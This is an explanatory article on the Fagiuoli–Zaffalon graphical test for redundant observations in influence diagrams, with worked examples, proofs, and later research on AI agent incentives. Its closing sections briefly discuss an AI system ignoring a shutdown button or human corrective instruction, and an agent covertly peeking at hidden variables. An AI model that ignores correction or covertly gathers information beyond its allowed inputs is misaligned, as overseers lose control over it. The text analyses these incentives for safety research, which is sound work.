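# The Fagiuoli–Zaffalon criterion for redundant observations in influence diagrams

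## What is an influence diagram, and when is an observation redundant in it?

The Fagiuoli–Zaffalon criterion, which Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon published in 1998, identifies observations that a decision-maker facing uncertainty can ignore without loss. It starts from an influence diagram, which shows which quantities in a problem affect which others, and uses no probabilities or payoffs. Influence diagrams are a standard tool of decision analysis, which applies probability and utility theory to practical choices.

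Influence diagrams grew out of an attempt to measure the value of intelligence reports. The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used them in 1973, in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency that modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, credit Miller with the notation and Ronald Howard with the name. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, presented the diagrams as both a formal description that a computer can process and a picture that people without technical training can follow. Their article had circulated as a technical report since 1981, and Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that readers had trouble finding the original.

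### Nodes, arrows and policies

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, meaning a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Chance nodes represent uncertain quantities, such as tomorrow's weather, and decision nodes represent choices. Utility nodes represent payoffs, which are numbers that express how much the decision-maker values an outcome. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the total payoff is their sum.

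An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities of that quantity may depend on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a utility node means that the payoff may depend on the tail node. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the decision-maker knows the tail node's value when making the choice. That tail node is called an observation.

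The textbook section *12.3 Sequential Decisions* (artint.info) gives a small example in which an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella. It rains with probability 0.3, and the agent sees a forecast (sunny, cloudy or rainy) that is right more often than not. Leaving the umbrella has a utility of 100 on a dry day and 0 in the rain. Taking it has a utility of 20 on a dry day and 70 in the rain. The diagram has arrows from the weather to the forecast, from the forecast to the decision, and from both the weather and the decision to the utility. It has no arrow from the weather to the decision, because the agent doesn't see the weather before deciding.

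A policy is a rule that gives a choice at each decision for every combination of observed values. "Take the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is one of eight policies here, since there are three forecasts and two choices for each. The expected utility of a policy π is the average payoff of an agent that follows it:

EU(π) = Σ P(ω) · u(ω)

The sum runs over every course of events ω consistent with π, where P(ω) is the probability of ω and u(ω) is its payoff. Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy has the highest expected utility of the eight policies, 77. Sunny forecasts contribute 49 of this, cloudy ones 14 and rainy ones 14.

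### The value of an observation

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, trace the idea of a value of information to Howard's work of 1966. For a variable X and a decision, it is a difference between two optima:

value of information of X = (best expected utility with X observed) − (best expected utility without it)

Only the information link from X is added or removed, and everything else in the problem stays fixed. Without the forecast, the agent can either always take the umbrella, which yields 35, or always leave it, which yields 70, so the forecast is worth 77 − 70 = 7. Observing the weather itself would raise the best expected utility to 91. artint.info's *12.4 The Value of Information and Control* therefore gives the value of perfect weather information, for an agent that already has the forecast, as 91 − 77 = 14.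 This is also the most the agent should pay for any better forecast.

The value of information is never negative because, as Shachter explains in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, a free observation lets the decision-maker choose differently for each value observed but does not force a different choice. The value is therefore zero exactly when some optimal policy ignores the observation.

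An observation is material if its value of information is positive in a model whose probabilities and payoffs are all specified. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) illustrates this with a simple decision problem. An agent earns 1 for correctly naming the result of a fair coin toss and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin has four deterministic policies. Naming what it sees always earns 1, naming the opposite always earns 0, and "always heads" and "always tails" each earn 0.5 on average. An agent that does not see the coin has only the last two policies, and choosing between them at random would not help. The observation is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it is material.

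### The graph and the numbers

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the graph from the model. The graph shows only which variables can affect which. A model adds a range of values for each variable and probabilities for every node except the decisions. Many models fit the same graph, and an observation can be material in some of them and useless in others.

In the coin problem, the graph is the same whatever the coin's bias, but the value of seeing the coin depends on that bias. If heads comes up with probability p, an agent that cannot see the coin does best to guess the more likely side, for an expected payoff of max(p, 1 − p). Seeing the coin is therefore worth 1 − max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.5 for a fair coin, 0.1 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

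If we now delete the arrow from the coin to the payoff, the payoff depends only on the agent's call. The agent can still look at the coin before calling. But as Carey and colleagues point out, the coin and the payoff are independent given the call, so every model that fits this graph has an optimal policy that ignores the coin.

If a graphical test shows that an observation is worthless, the observation is worthless in every model that fits the graph, whatever the model's probabilities and utilities. If the test doesn't show this, the observation may still be worthless in a particular model, but we need that model's probabilities and utilities to find out.

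Some questions require more information than the graph but less than the full model. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fix the order of events and the probabilities but leave the payoffs open. They study the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the decision-maker's expected payoff, over all nonnegative payoffs. In one of their examples, a used car is equally likely to be good or a lemon, and a perfect inspection can at most double the buyer's expected payoff. The factor is the same in the coin problem, where seeing the coin raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1. Computing such factors is hard in general. Deciding whether perfect information can reach a given factor is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is much easier to use d-separation to determine whether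 the graph of a single decision allows any gain at all.

### d-separation

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are independent given a third if this holds for someone who already knows the third. d-separation is a test of a graph's paths that, if passed, guarantees such independence without any calculation. A path here is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Each intermediate node on a path fits one of three patterns.

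In a chain A → B → C, knowing B blocks the path between A and C. Shachter's example is the value of a stock yesterday, today and tomorrow, with no direct arrow from yesterday to tomorrow. Yesterday's value helps predict tomorrow's only through today's, so an investor who knows today's value learns nothing more about tomorrow's from yesterday's.

In a fork, A ← B → C, a common cause links two effects, and knowing the cause again blocks the path. Suppose several patients receive the same experimental drug. If the first few recover, the next one is more likely to recover too, because the earlier recoveries suggest that the drug works. A doctor who already knew exactly how effective the drug was would learn nothing about the next patient from the earlier ones.

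In a collider, A → B ← C, two causes share an effect, and the rule is reversed. The path is closed while B is unknown and opens once B is known. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two are independent, so news of an earthquake alone gives a householder no reason to suspect a burglar. Once the householder knows the alarm has sounded, they become dependent, because an earthquake would account for the alarm and make a burglary less likely. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice's *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000) describes this effect under its usual name, "explaining away". Knowing about something further downstream of the alarm, such as a telephone call from the security company, also opens the path.

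For example, suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have probability 0.1 on a given night, independently, and the alarm sounds whenever at least one of them happens. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.19, and hearing it raises the probability of a burglary from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Learning that an earthquake happened lowers the probability of a burglary back to 0.1.

A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider whose middle node and all its descendants are outside the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

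Colliders complicate the choice of which observations to discard, because the value of one observation can depend on which others are available. Suppose the householder receives a payoff of 1 for correctly judging whether there is a burglar. With no information, the best judgement is "no burglar", which is right with probability 0.9. An earthquake report alone leaves that probability at 0.9, so it is worth nothing. The alarm alone raises it to 0.91, and the alarm and report together raise it to 0.99. The report is therefore worth 0.08 to a householder who can also hear the alarm.

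The opposite happens in an example from Everitt and colleagues, where one observation makes another redundant. A machine learning system recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe, but it does receive a step count from a fitness tracker. Suppose it also receives an estimate of walking distance that a program computes from the step count alone. The estimate carries information about the user's activity, so it could be useful if the system had no step count. It adds nothing here because the only path from activity to the estimate is a chain through the step count, which the system already observes.

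*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) reviews two results on what a graph implies about independence. Whenever d-separation holds in a graph, the corresponding independence holds in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If d-separation fails, the variables are dependent in at least one such distribution, so no method that uses only the graph could find more independences. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds every variable d-separated from a given one in time proportional to the number of arrows.

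The second result guarantees a dependence in only one distribution, which might be an exception. Meek (2013), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proves that if one draws the probabilities for a graph at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of an independence that d-separation misses is zero. Such independences can still occur. Shachter describes a contest in which the contestant wins a prize if two coins match. With fair coins, seeing one coin does not change the probability of winning, although an arrow runs from each coin to the prize. But this requires an exact balance. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.51, seeing the first coin does change the probability of winning.

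Meek's theorem is about dependence, but dependence alone does not give an observation value. The observation must also be able to change the best choice. In the umbrella example, if an agent without an umbrella in the rain receives 60 instead of 0, leaving the umbrella at home is the better choice after every forecast, including a rainy one. The forecast then has no value, although it is as informative about the weather as before. This does not depend on an exact balance of payoffs, since slightly different payoffs would give the same result.

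### What redundant observations cost

Although an observation can never do harm, it is useful to identify the useless ones because each of them enlarges the set of policies. With k binary observations there are 2^k combinations of observed values, and a policy for a yes-or-no decision specifies an answer for each combination, so there are 2^(2^k) deterministic policies.

| Binary observations (k) | Combinations of values | Deterministic policies |
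|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

Policies that randomise would add infinitely many more, but Carey and colleagues note that none of them beats the best deterministic one. With several decisions, the number of policies is the product of the counts for each decision. In a fire alarm problem on artint.info, an agent first decides whether to check for smoke, with one binary observation, and then whether to call the fire department, with three. This gives 4 × 256 = 1,024 policies.

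In a problem with four binary observations, removing one redundant observation cuts the number of policies from 65,536 to 256, and removing two leaves 16. Good algorithms avoid listing every policy by finding the best choice separately for each combination of observed values, but the number of combinations still doubles with every binary observation. Identifying redundant observations early can also save work in building the model. Its numbers often come from interviews with experts, and Geiger and colleagues remark that eliciting numbers with no bearing on the decision is wasted effort. A test that needs only the graph can run before anyone has supplied a probability.

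## How does the Fagiuoli–Zaffalon test find redundant observations?

*A Note About Redundancy in Influence Diagrams* (Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, 1998) defines a graphical criterion for identifying and removing redundant parts of an influence diagram. According to the abstract, a diagram can contain arrows that a complete description of the problem doesn't need. These arrows may be hard to detect and can make solving the problem exponentially slower. Removing the redundant parts gives a simpler diagram that leads to an equivalent optimal policy with less computation. The account below follows the abstract and later papers that describe the criterion, and it uses their notation.

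Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, first presented in 1999, explain why redundant observations add computation. Programs that solve influence diagrams typically eliminate variables one at a time, starting with the latest. Each elimination produces a table over the remaining neighbouring variables, and eliminating a decision produces a table with a choice for each combination of values the decision-maker could have observed by then. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, describes a problem in which the decision-maker knows five variables before the last decision but needs only one. If all five are binary, dropping the other four shrinks the table of choices from 32 rows to 2.

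The 1998 criterion applies to diagrams with several decisions but only one utility node, as Everitt and colleagues reported in 2019. Later authors allowed several utility nodes, and their single-decision version of the test is the easiest to follow.

### The test for a single decision

Let D be the decision, Pa(D) the set of its observations, and U(D) the set of utility nodes downstream of D, meaning those that one can reach from D by following the arrows. An observation X is nonrequisite if

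X ⊥ U(D) | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

The symbol ⊥ stands for d-separation, and the known variables, to the right of the bar, are the decision and all its observations except X. If the condition fails, X is requisite. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the test in this form and attributes the criterion to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) uses the same definition.

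The test treats the other observations as known because X is useful only if it adds something to them. It also treats the decision D as known because the agent considers its options one at a time, comparing what each would yield given what it has seen. If D were not treated as known, the chain from X through D to the utility would be open for every observation, and the test would never find one redundant.

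The test includes only utilities downstream of D because the choice cannot change any others. For example, Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, describes an experimenter who first designs an experiment and later chooses an action. The benefit of the action depends on an unknown state of the world, and the cost of the experiment depends on its design. The experimenter has already spent that money when choosing the action, so the cost is not downstream of that choice and the test leaves it out.

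### Searching the paths

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper also explains how to carry out the test by hand. To test an observation X:

1. Mark the decision D and every observation except X.
2. Follow the arrows forward from D to a utility node.
3. From that utility node, move backwards against the arrows, stopping at any marked node.
4. At any unmarked node on the way, you may turn round and move forward along the arrows.
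5. If you reach a marked node while moving forward, turn round there and move backwards again.

X is requisite if some route from a utility node downstream of D reaches it. If every route runs out first, X is nonrequisite.

These rules restate d-separation. A route passes through an unmarked node as it would through an open chain or fork, and turns back at a marked node as it would at an open collider.

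In the fitness example, the system observes the step count and the distance estimate computed from it, but not the user's activity. To test the distance estimate, we mark the recommendation and the step count. From fitness we can move back to the recommendation, where the route stops, or to activity. From activity we can move forward to the step count, but because it is marked, we can only go back to activity from there. The search never reaches the distance estimate, so the estimate is nonrequisite.

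To test the step count, we mark the recommendation and the distance estimate instead. The route from fitness back to activity and forward to the step count is now open, so the step count is requisite.

Shachter's example of an experimenter shows why the search must be able to turn back at a marked node. Before choosing the action, the experimenter knows some historical data about the state, the design of the experiment and its result, which depends on both the design and the state. The design has no direct influence on the state or on the benefit of the action. But the search can move from the benefit back to the state, forward to the result, and back to the design. The design is therefore requisite, because the experimenter needs to know how the experiment worked to interpret its result. If the experimenter could observe the state directly, every route from the benefit would stop there,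 so the historical data, the design and the result would all be nonrequisite.

Shachter's Bayes-ball algorithm, first presented in 1998, automates this kind of search by sending an imaginary ball through the graph from the utility nodes. If the ball reaches an unobserved chance node from a parent (a node with an arrow into it), it moves on to the node's children (the nodes its arrows point to). If it comes from a child, it goes to all the node's parents and children. At an observed node, a ball from a parent goes back to all the node's parents, and a ball from a child stops. The ball travels along each arrow at most once in each direction, so the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

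A single run of Bayes-ball tests all the observations, whereas the search by hand tests them one at a time. One run is enough because whether the ball reaches a node depends only on the nodes along the way, not on whether the node itself is observed. We can therefore mark all the observations at the start and reject those the ball never reaches. However, Nielsen and Jensen found that when there are several decisions, the algorithm can keep observations that don't matter.

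### Why ignoring a rejected observation costs nothing

A test is sound if it never marks an observation as redundant when it could matter. *Agent Incentives* credits Fagiuoli and Zaffalon with an early soundness proof for this criterion. The short argument below follows the one Everitt and colleagues gave in 2019.

Let x be the value of X, o the values of the other observations, d a choice, and U the sum of the payoffs downstream of D. If the test rejects X, then d-separation guarantees that X tells us nothing more about these payoffs once we know d and o. For all values that can occur together,

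E[U | d, o, x] = E[U | d, o]

where E[U | d, o, x] is the expected payoff of choosing d after observing o and x. For each o, let d\*(o) be a choice that maximises the right-hand side. Such a choice exists if the number of options is finite. Because the two sides are equal for every d, d\*(o) also maximises the left-hand side, whatever x is. An agent that sees X can therefore follow the rule d\*(o), which ignores X, and still do as well as possible.

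Averaging over everything the agent might observe gives

Σ P(o, x) · max E[U | d, o, x] = Σ P(o) · max E[U | d, o]

where each maximum is over the choices d. The left-hand side is the best expected payoff with X observed, and the right-hand side is the best without it. Their difference is the value of information of X, which is zero.

The choice at D does not influence the remaining utilities, which are not downstream of D, so their expected sum is the same under every policy. This sum adds the same constant to both sides, so the difference is still zero.

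This last step works only because the payoffs are added together. Suppose the experimenter is less willing to take risks after an expensive experiment. The amount already spent could then affect which action is best, so the diagram would need a single utility node for the experimenter's satisfaction with the overall result, with arrows from the design, the state and the action, instead of separate utility nodes for cost and benefit. The test would then keep the design even if the experimenter could observe the state.

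Conversely, if a modeller merges additive payoffs into one utility node, the graph no longer shows that the cost and the benefit are added, so the test has to allow for models in which they interact. Support for several utility nodes can therefore help the test identify more observations as redundant, even with only one decision.

### The fitness tracker in numbers

To check the test against a full model, suppose the user's activity is high or low with equal probability. The step count matches activity with probability 0.9, and the distance estimate matches the step count with probability 0.8. The payoff is 1 if the recommended calorie intake matches the user's activity and 0 otherwise.

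| Step count | Distance estimate | Probability | Probability that activity is high | Best recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Long | 0.4 | 0.9 | High intake |
| High | Short | 0.1 | 0.9 | High intake |
| Low | Long | 0.1 | 0.1 | Low intake |
| Low | Short | 0.4 | 0.1 | Low intake |

The distance estimate never changes the probability of high activity once the step count is known. Even when the two disagree, the best recommendation follows the step count. The expected payoff is 0.9 with both observations or with the step count alone, so the estimate adds no value here.

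With the distance estimate alone, the best recommendation is right if the estimate and the step count are both accurate or if their errors cancel. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The step count therefore adds 0.9 − 0.74 = 0.16 for a system that already has the estimate. The test correctly keeps the step count and drops the estimate.

Without either observation, the system can only guess, and its expected payoff is 0.5. If the tracker stopped sending step counts, the distance estimate would raise the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.74, so it would be worth 0.24. The test would no longer find the estimate redundant, because the step count would be unmarked and the search could pass through it to the estimate.

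### Useless observations that the test keeps

The test can keep an observation that is worthless in a particular model. Suppose the distance estimate comes from a satellite positioning system instead of the step count, so that it depends directly on activity. The test then keeps it. If the estimate matches activity with probability 0.8, and its errors are independent of the step count's, observing it still doesn't raise the expected payoff. When the two disagree, the step count is right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so the system should always follow the step count. But if the estimate matched activity with probability 0.95, following it instead would raise the expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.95.

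Both models have the same graph, so the test has to keep the estimate in both. Everitt and colleagues therefore list as a limitation of their method that an observation can appear to matter in the graph when it doesn't.

Perfect copies are another example. Suppose the system has two sensors that always report the user's activity correctly. The system doesn't observe activity itself, so an open path runs from each sensor through activity to fitness. The test keeps both sensors, although either one alone guarantees a payoff of 1. Again, the graph doesn't show how accurate the sensors are. If they were independently right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, adding the better sensor to a system that already had the other would raise the expected payoff by 0.1. Since either sensor could be the better one, the graph gives no reason to reject either.

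A modeller can sometimes draw the diagram so that the test detects the redundancy. If the second sensor copies the first one's reading, its only incoming arrow should come from the first sensor, and the test will then identify it as redundant. Bayes-ball can also use the fact that a node is an exact function of its parents, because its value is then known once theirs are. This doesn't help with two sensors that measure activity separately, because the algorithm would have to work backwards from a reading to the activity that caused it. Shachter suggests representing such invertible relationships as a possible extension of the algorithm.

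### Removing all the rejected links together

The perfect sensors also show that removing several worthless observations at once can lower the expected payoff. Each sensor is worth nothing to a system that has the other, but removing both lowers the expected payoff from 1 to 0.5. Removing several observations that the graphical test rejects cannot lower it.

Suppose the test rejects two observations, X and Y, and let Z stand for the decision and the remaining observations. The test has shown that

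U(D) ⊥ X | Y, Z and U(D) ⊥ Y | X, Z

and we want to conclude that U(D) ⊥ {X, Y} | Z, so that Z alone blocks every path to both. If it did not, there would be an open path from a utility node in U(D) to X or Y. Follow this path until it first reaches one of them, say X. This part of the path does not pass through Y, so adding Y to the known variables cannot block it. But then X would not be d-separated from the utilities given Y and Z, which contradicts the test's result. The same argument applies if the path reaches Y first.

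Everitt and colleagues call this the intersection property of d-separation and apply it repeatedly to cover any number of rejected observations. The soundness argument then works as before, with x standing for the values of all the rejected observations. Independence in a particular probability distribution doesn't always have this property. For example, with two perfect sensors, the payoff of any given recommendation is independent of each sensor's reading given the other's, but not of the two readings together.

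Removing the rejected links doesn't make any other observation nonrequisite either. Suppose Y was requisite at first but became nonrequisite after we removed X. The remaining known variables would then block every path from the utilities to Y, and together with Y they would block every path to X. They would therefore block every path to both, so Y would have been nonrequisite from the start. For a single decision, one round of tests on the original graph is thus enough to find the minimal reduction, in which no nonrequisite information link remains.

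An optimal policy for the original diagram is easy to adapt to the minimal reduction. For each combination of the remaining observations, we pick values of the removed observations that could occur with it, and follow the original policy as if we had observed those values. In the fitness example, the system could always treat the distance estimate as "long". The values must be possible given the remaining observations, because an optimal policy can prescribe anything for a combination that never occurs.

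The minimal reduction of the fitness example has two combinations of observed values instead of four, and 4 deterministic policies instead of 16. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, note that their solution algorithm still gives the right answer if nonrequisite links are left in place, but it does unnecessary computation. They use the same d-separation test for diagrams with several decisions, where the order of examining the decisions also matters.

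## What did later work on AI incentives add to the test?

About twenty years after Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published their criterion, researchers at DeepMind applied it to predict what information an AI system would use. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues credited Fagiuoli and Zaffalon, along with Lauritzen and Nilsson, with showing that the test is sound for variables the decision-maker already observes. Everitt's group extended the test to unobserved variables and proved that, for a single decision, it is also complete, meaning that it rejects every observation that the graph alone can show to be useless.

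### From faster computation to incentives

Earlier authors mainly wanted to delete arrows so that a computer could find the best policy faster. Everitt and colleagues treat a machine learning system as the decision-maker and its training objective as the utility. If an observation is requisite, a system that pursues its objective well may come to rely on that observation, and a designer can learn this from the graph before training the system.

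Variables that the system can't observe also matter for this purpose. To test one, we add an information link from it to the decision and apply the usual test. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, because the new link would then create a cycle. In the fitness example, the search reaches the user's activity directly from fitness, so observing activity could be valuable. With the numbers used earlier, the system earns 0.9 from the step count and would earn 1 if it could observe activity, so observing activity is worth 0.1.

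An agent may partly infer a useful variable that it can't see, as the fitness system does from the step count. If the diagram leaves out some of the agent's options, the agent may also find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where men were admitted at a higher rate because women applied to more competitive departments. They compare two hypothetical universities that both see only an applicant's choice of department. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students, and it would gain nothing from learning an applicant's gender. The other covertly wants to change the balance of men and women, so it would benefit from knowing gender and may use the choice of department as a proxy. The two have the same information links and differ only in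 their objectives. Outsiders may not know a university's real objective, but the developers of a machine learning system know which objective they train it on.

### Why completeness needs its own proof

A completeness proof must show that every observation the test keeps has positive value in at least one model that fits the graph. Any graphical test that rejected more observations would then sometimes reject a useful one.

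The corresponding result for d-separation guarantees only dependence, which isn't enough. As in the umbrella example, a forecast can change the expected payoffs but leave the best choice the same. An observation can also change the probabilities of different payoffs without changing any expected payoff. Suppose an agent can bet on a fair coin or decline, and observes whether the stake is 1 or 100. The stake changes the spread of possible payoffs, but the expected payoff of betting is 0 either way.

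The proof therefore has to construct a model in which the observation improves the agent's choice. Carey and colleagues (2024) describe this model using two paths. The control path follows the arrows from the decision to a utility node. The info path connects the observation to the same utility node and is open given the decision and the other observations. The model needs only these paths and the arrows leading from any colliders to observations. All other variables are constant.

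If the info path has no colliders, the model works like the coin problem. A fair coin toss sets a bit at one node, the nodes along the path copy it to the observation and the payoff, and the agent earns 1 for matching it. The observation is again worth 0.5.

### The XOR construction

A collider can't just pass a bit along, because it receives two independent bits. The proof combines them with exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

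In the smallest case, the agent earns 1 for correctly naming a hidden bit Q. It sees two other bits, X and O = X XOR Q. X and Q are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The info path is X → O ← Q → payoff, which is open because the agent observes O.

| X | Q | O = X XOR Q | X XOR O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither X nor O alone gives any information about Q, since Q is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either one. With only one of them, the agent earns 0.5 on average, the same as with neither. With both, it can compute X XOR O, which always equals Q, and earn 1. Each observation is therefore worth 0.5 to an agent that has the other.

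A longer info path can have several colliders. Let S₀, S₁, …, Sₘ be independent random bits at the forks along the path. X is a copy of S₀, and the agent must match Sₘ. Each collider is the XOR of the bits on either side of it. Because the path is open, the agent observes each collider or something downstream of it, so the model can supply a copy Oᵢ of every collider. Then

X XOR O₁ XOR … XOR Oₘ = Sₘ

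because every other bit appears twice and cancels out. Without X, the agent knows only which neighbouring bits differ. Flipping all the S bits would leave every Oᵢ unchanged, so Sₘ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent can expect only 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues wrote the same construction with the values 1 and −1 and multiplication in place of XOR. They also had to handle colliders whose downstream paths meet. In the 2019 proof, a single observation can record several colliders' values. In 2021, they instead rerouted the info path through the meeting point, which reduces the number of colliders.

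One such model is enough to prove completeness, but it shows only that the observation can be valuable. In 2019 the authors suggested that Meek's theorem could probably be adapted to show that almost all models have an incentive if the graph permits one. The umbrella example counts against this for the value of information, because the forecast can be worthless even when the payoffs are not exactly balanced. Randomly chosen probabilities and payoffs could therefore easily produce a model in which a requisite observation has no value.

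### Other proofs

Nielsen and Jensen offered a completeness proof in 1999. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues accepted it but were unsure whether every variable Nielsen and Jensen called "required" met the 2019 paper's definition of "requisite". By 2021, Everitt and colleagues had found two flaws in the 1999 proof and described their own as the first correct one.

The first flaw concerns which variables count as known. Nielsen and Jensen call a variable required if it is d-connected to a relevant utility given everything observed before the decision. Those observations include the variable itself, and a known variable is d-separated from everything else, so the rule, taken literally, would miss every useful observation. This may be only a slip in notation, since the problem disappears if we treat the decision and the other observations as known, as in the test above.

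The second, more serious flaw is in Nielsen and Jensen's argument that an observation is required if it changes the probabilities of the variables that determine the payoff. This doesn't follow, because in the betting example the size of the stake changes the probabilities of different payoffs without affecting the best choice.

Everitt and colleagues also credit two 2020 papers with discovering the completeness result independently. One is Lee and Bareinboim's *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*, which is about which variables an agent should act on and which it should observe. For a single decision, their graphical condition matches the test. Their theorem guarantees a model and a policy for which dropping any observation changes the expected reward, if the agent's behaviour otherwise stays the same. Lee and Bareinboim treat separately whether the observation still matters once the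 agent has optimised its policy. They cite the 2019 paper as having used the condition for single decisions, so their work was not entirely independent.

The other result, from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022, first presented in 2020), concerns when a learner can match an expert's performance without seeing everything the expert sees. In one example, a system learns to drive from drone footage that shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front. In a simple model with binary variables, the right action depends on the XOR of the traffic data and the tail light. The human driver sees both and always gets a reward of 1, while a system that copies how often the driver takes each action given the traffic data averages only 0.5.

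Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is guaranteed to work exactly when some of the learner's observations d-separate the expert's action from the reward after we delete the arrows leaving the action. This resembles the completeness result, but it concerns whether a learner can match an expert rather than the value of an observation to an agent that optimises its own policy.

### Response incentives and the value of control

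An agent may have no way to respond to a variable, even if observing it would be useful. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Knowing the altitude would still be valuable, but this doesn't help us predict what the pilot will do. They therefore defined incentives that depend on what the agent can respond to and influence.

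A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that changing the variable from outside would sometimes change the decision. The agent doesn't have to observe the variable directly. The graph permits a response incentive exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to the decision. The minimal reduction leaves out nonrequisite links because an optimal policy can ignore any influence that arrives only through them. In the fitness example, activity, which affects the recommendation through the step count, can have a response incentive, but the distance estimate can't.

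Response incentives are sometimes desirable. For example, designers may want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button. Carey and colleagues noted in 2024 that if a human's corrective instruction can't reach the decision through a material observation, some optimal policy ignores the instruction.

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing how that variable behaves. This is possible in a graph exactly when the minimal reduction has a directed path from the variable to a utility node, which may pass through the decision. Better firmware for the fitness tracker, for instance, could make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. A better distance estimate would not help, because the minimal reduction removes the arrow from the estimate to the recommendation.

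The value of control can differ from the value of information. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so observing them could improve the recommendation. But controlling them has no value, since getting them dirty in some other way would not make the user fitter.

### Predicting students' grades

In an example from the 2021 paper, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its objective is accuracy. The diagram assumes that race affects which high school a student attends, and that the school affects the quality of their education and hence their grade. It also assumes that gender affects none of these.

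To test gender, we mark the prediction and the high school and search backwards from accuracy. The search passes through the grade and education but stops at the high school, so gender is nonrequisite. When we test the high school, the search reaches it, so it is requisite. The minimal reduction therefore keeps the link from high school to the prediction and drops the one from gender. The reduced diagram still has a directed path from race through high school to the prediction, so there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender.

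This matters for counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would not change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this requirement exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. An older graphical test checks only whether the original graph has a directed path from the attribute to the decision. Gender and race both have such a path, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

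The paper suggests removing high school from the model's inputs. No directed path then runs from race to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on race. However, race could now be useful to observe, because the model no longer knows the high school.

| Model's inputs | Could observing race help? | Can there be a response incentive on race? | Can there be one on gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
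| Gender and high school | No | Yes | No |
| Gender only | Yes | No | No |

For example, suppose there are two equally large racial groups and two schools. 70% of one group and 30% of the other attend the stronger school, and everyone else attends the weaker one. Students get a high grade with probability 0.9 at the stronger school and 0.1 at the weaker one. A model given the school predicts correctly with probability 0.9, and adding race doesn't improve its accuracy. Without the school, its accuracy falls to 0.5, but adding race would raise it to 0.66, a gain of 0.16.

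The same graph also fits a model in which students at the weaker school get a high grade with probability 0.6. The best prediction is then a high grade for everyone, so neither the school nor race has to affect it.

The conclusions also depend on the diagram being right. If another input, such as an applicant's postcode, depends on race, there can still be a response incentive on race after the high school is removed, because the postcode now helps predict the grade.

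Data alone may not reveal the correct diagram. If we reversed the arrow from race to high school, the graph would fit the same probabilities but have no directed path from race to the prediction. Unlike the test for the value of information, the criteria for the other incentives require arrows to represent causes. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know part of the causal structure because they chose the system's inputs and objective.

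Even with the right diagram, the absence of a response incentive on gender guarantees only that some optimal policy ignores gender, not that a trained model will. A model trained on a small sample might learn a chance correlation between gender and grades. In 2019 the authors acknowledged that assuming perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but defended the assumption as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. They also noted that an agent's incentives can depend as much on its beliefs as on the facts, and that not all agents reason causally.

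### Incentives to influence the world

Value of control can be positive even for variables that the agent can't influence. An instrumental control incentive also depends on what the agent can influence. To define it, we compare the expected payoff under an optimal policy with the expected payoff if one variable, X, took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, the two payoffs differ in some situation for some alternative decision.

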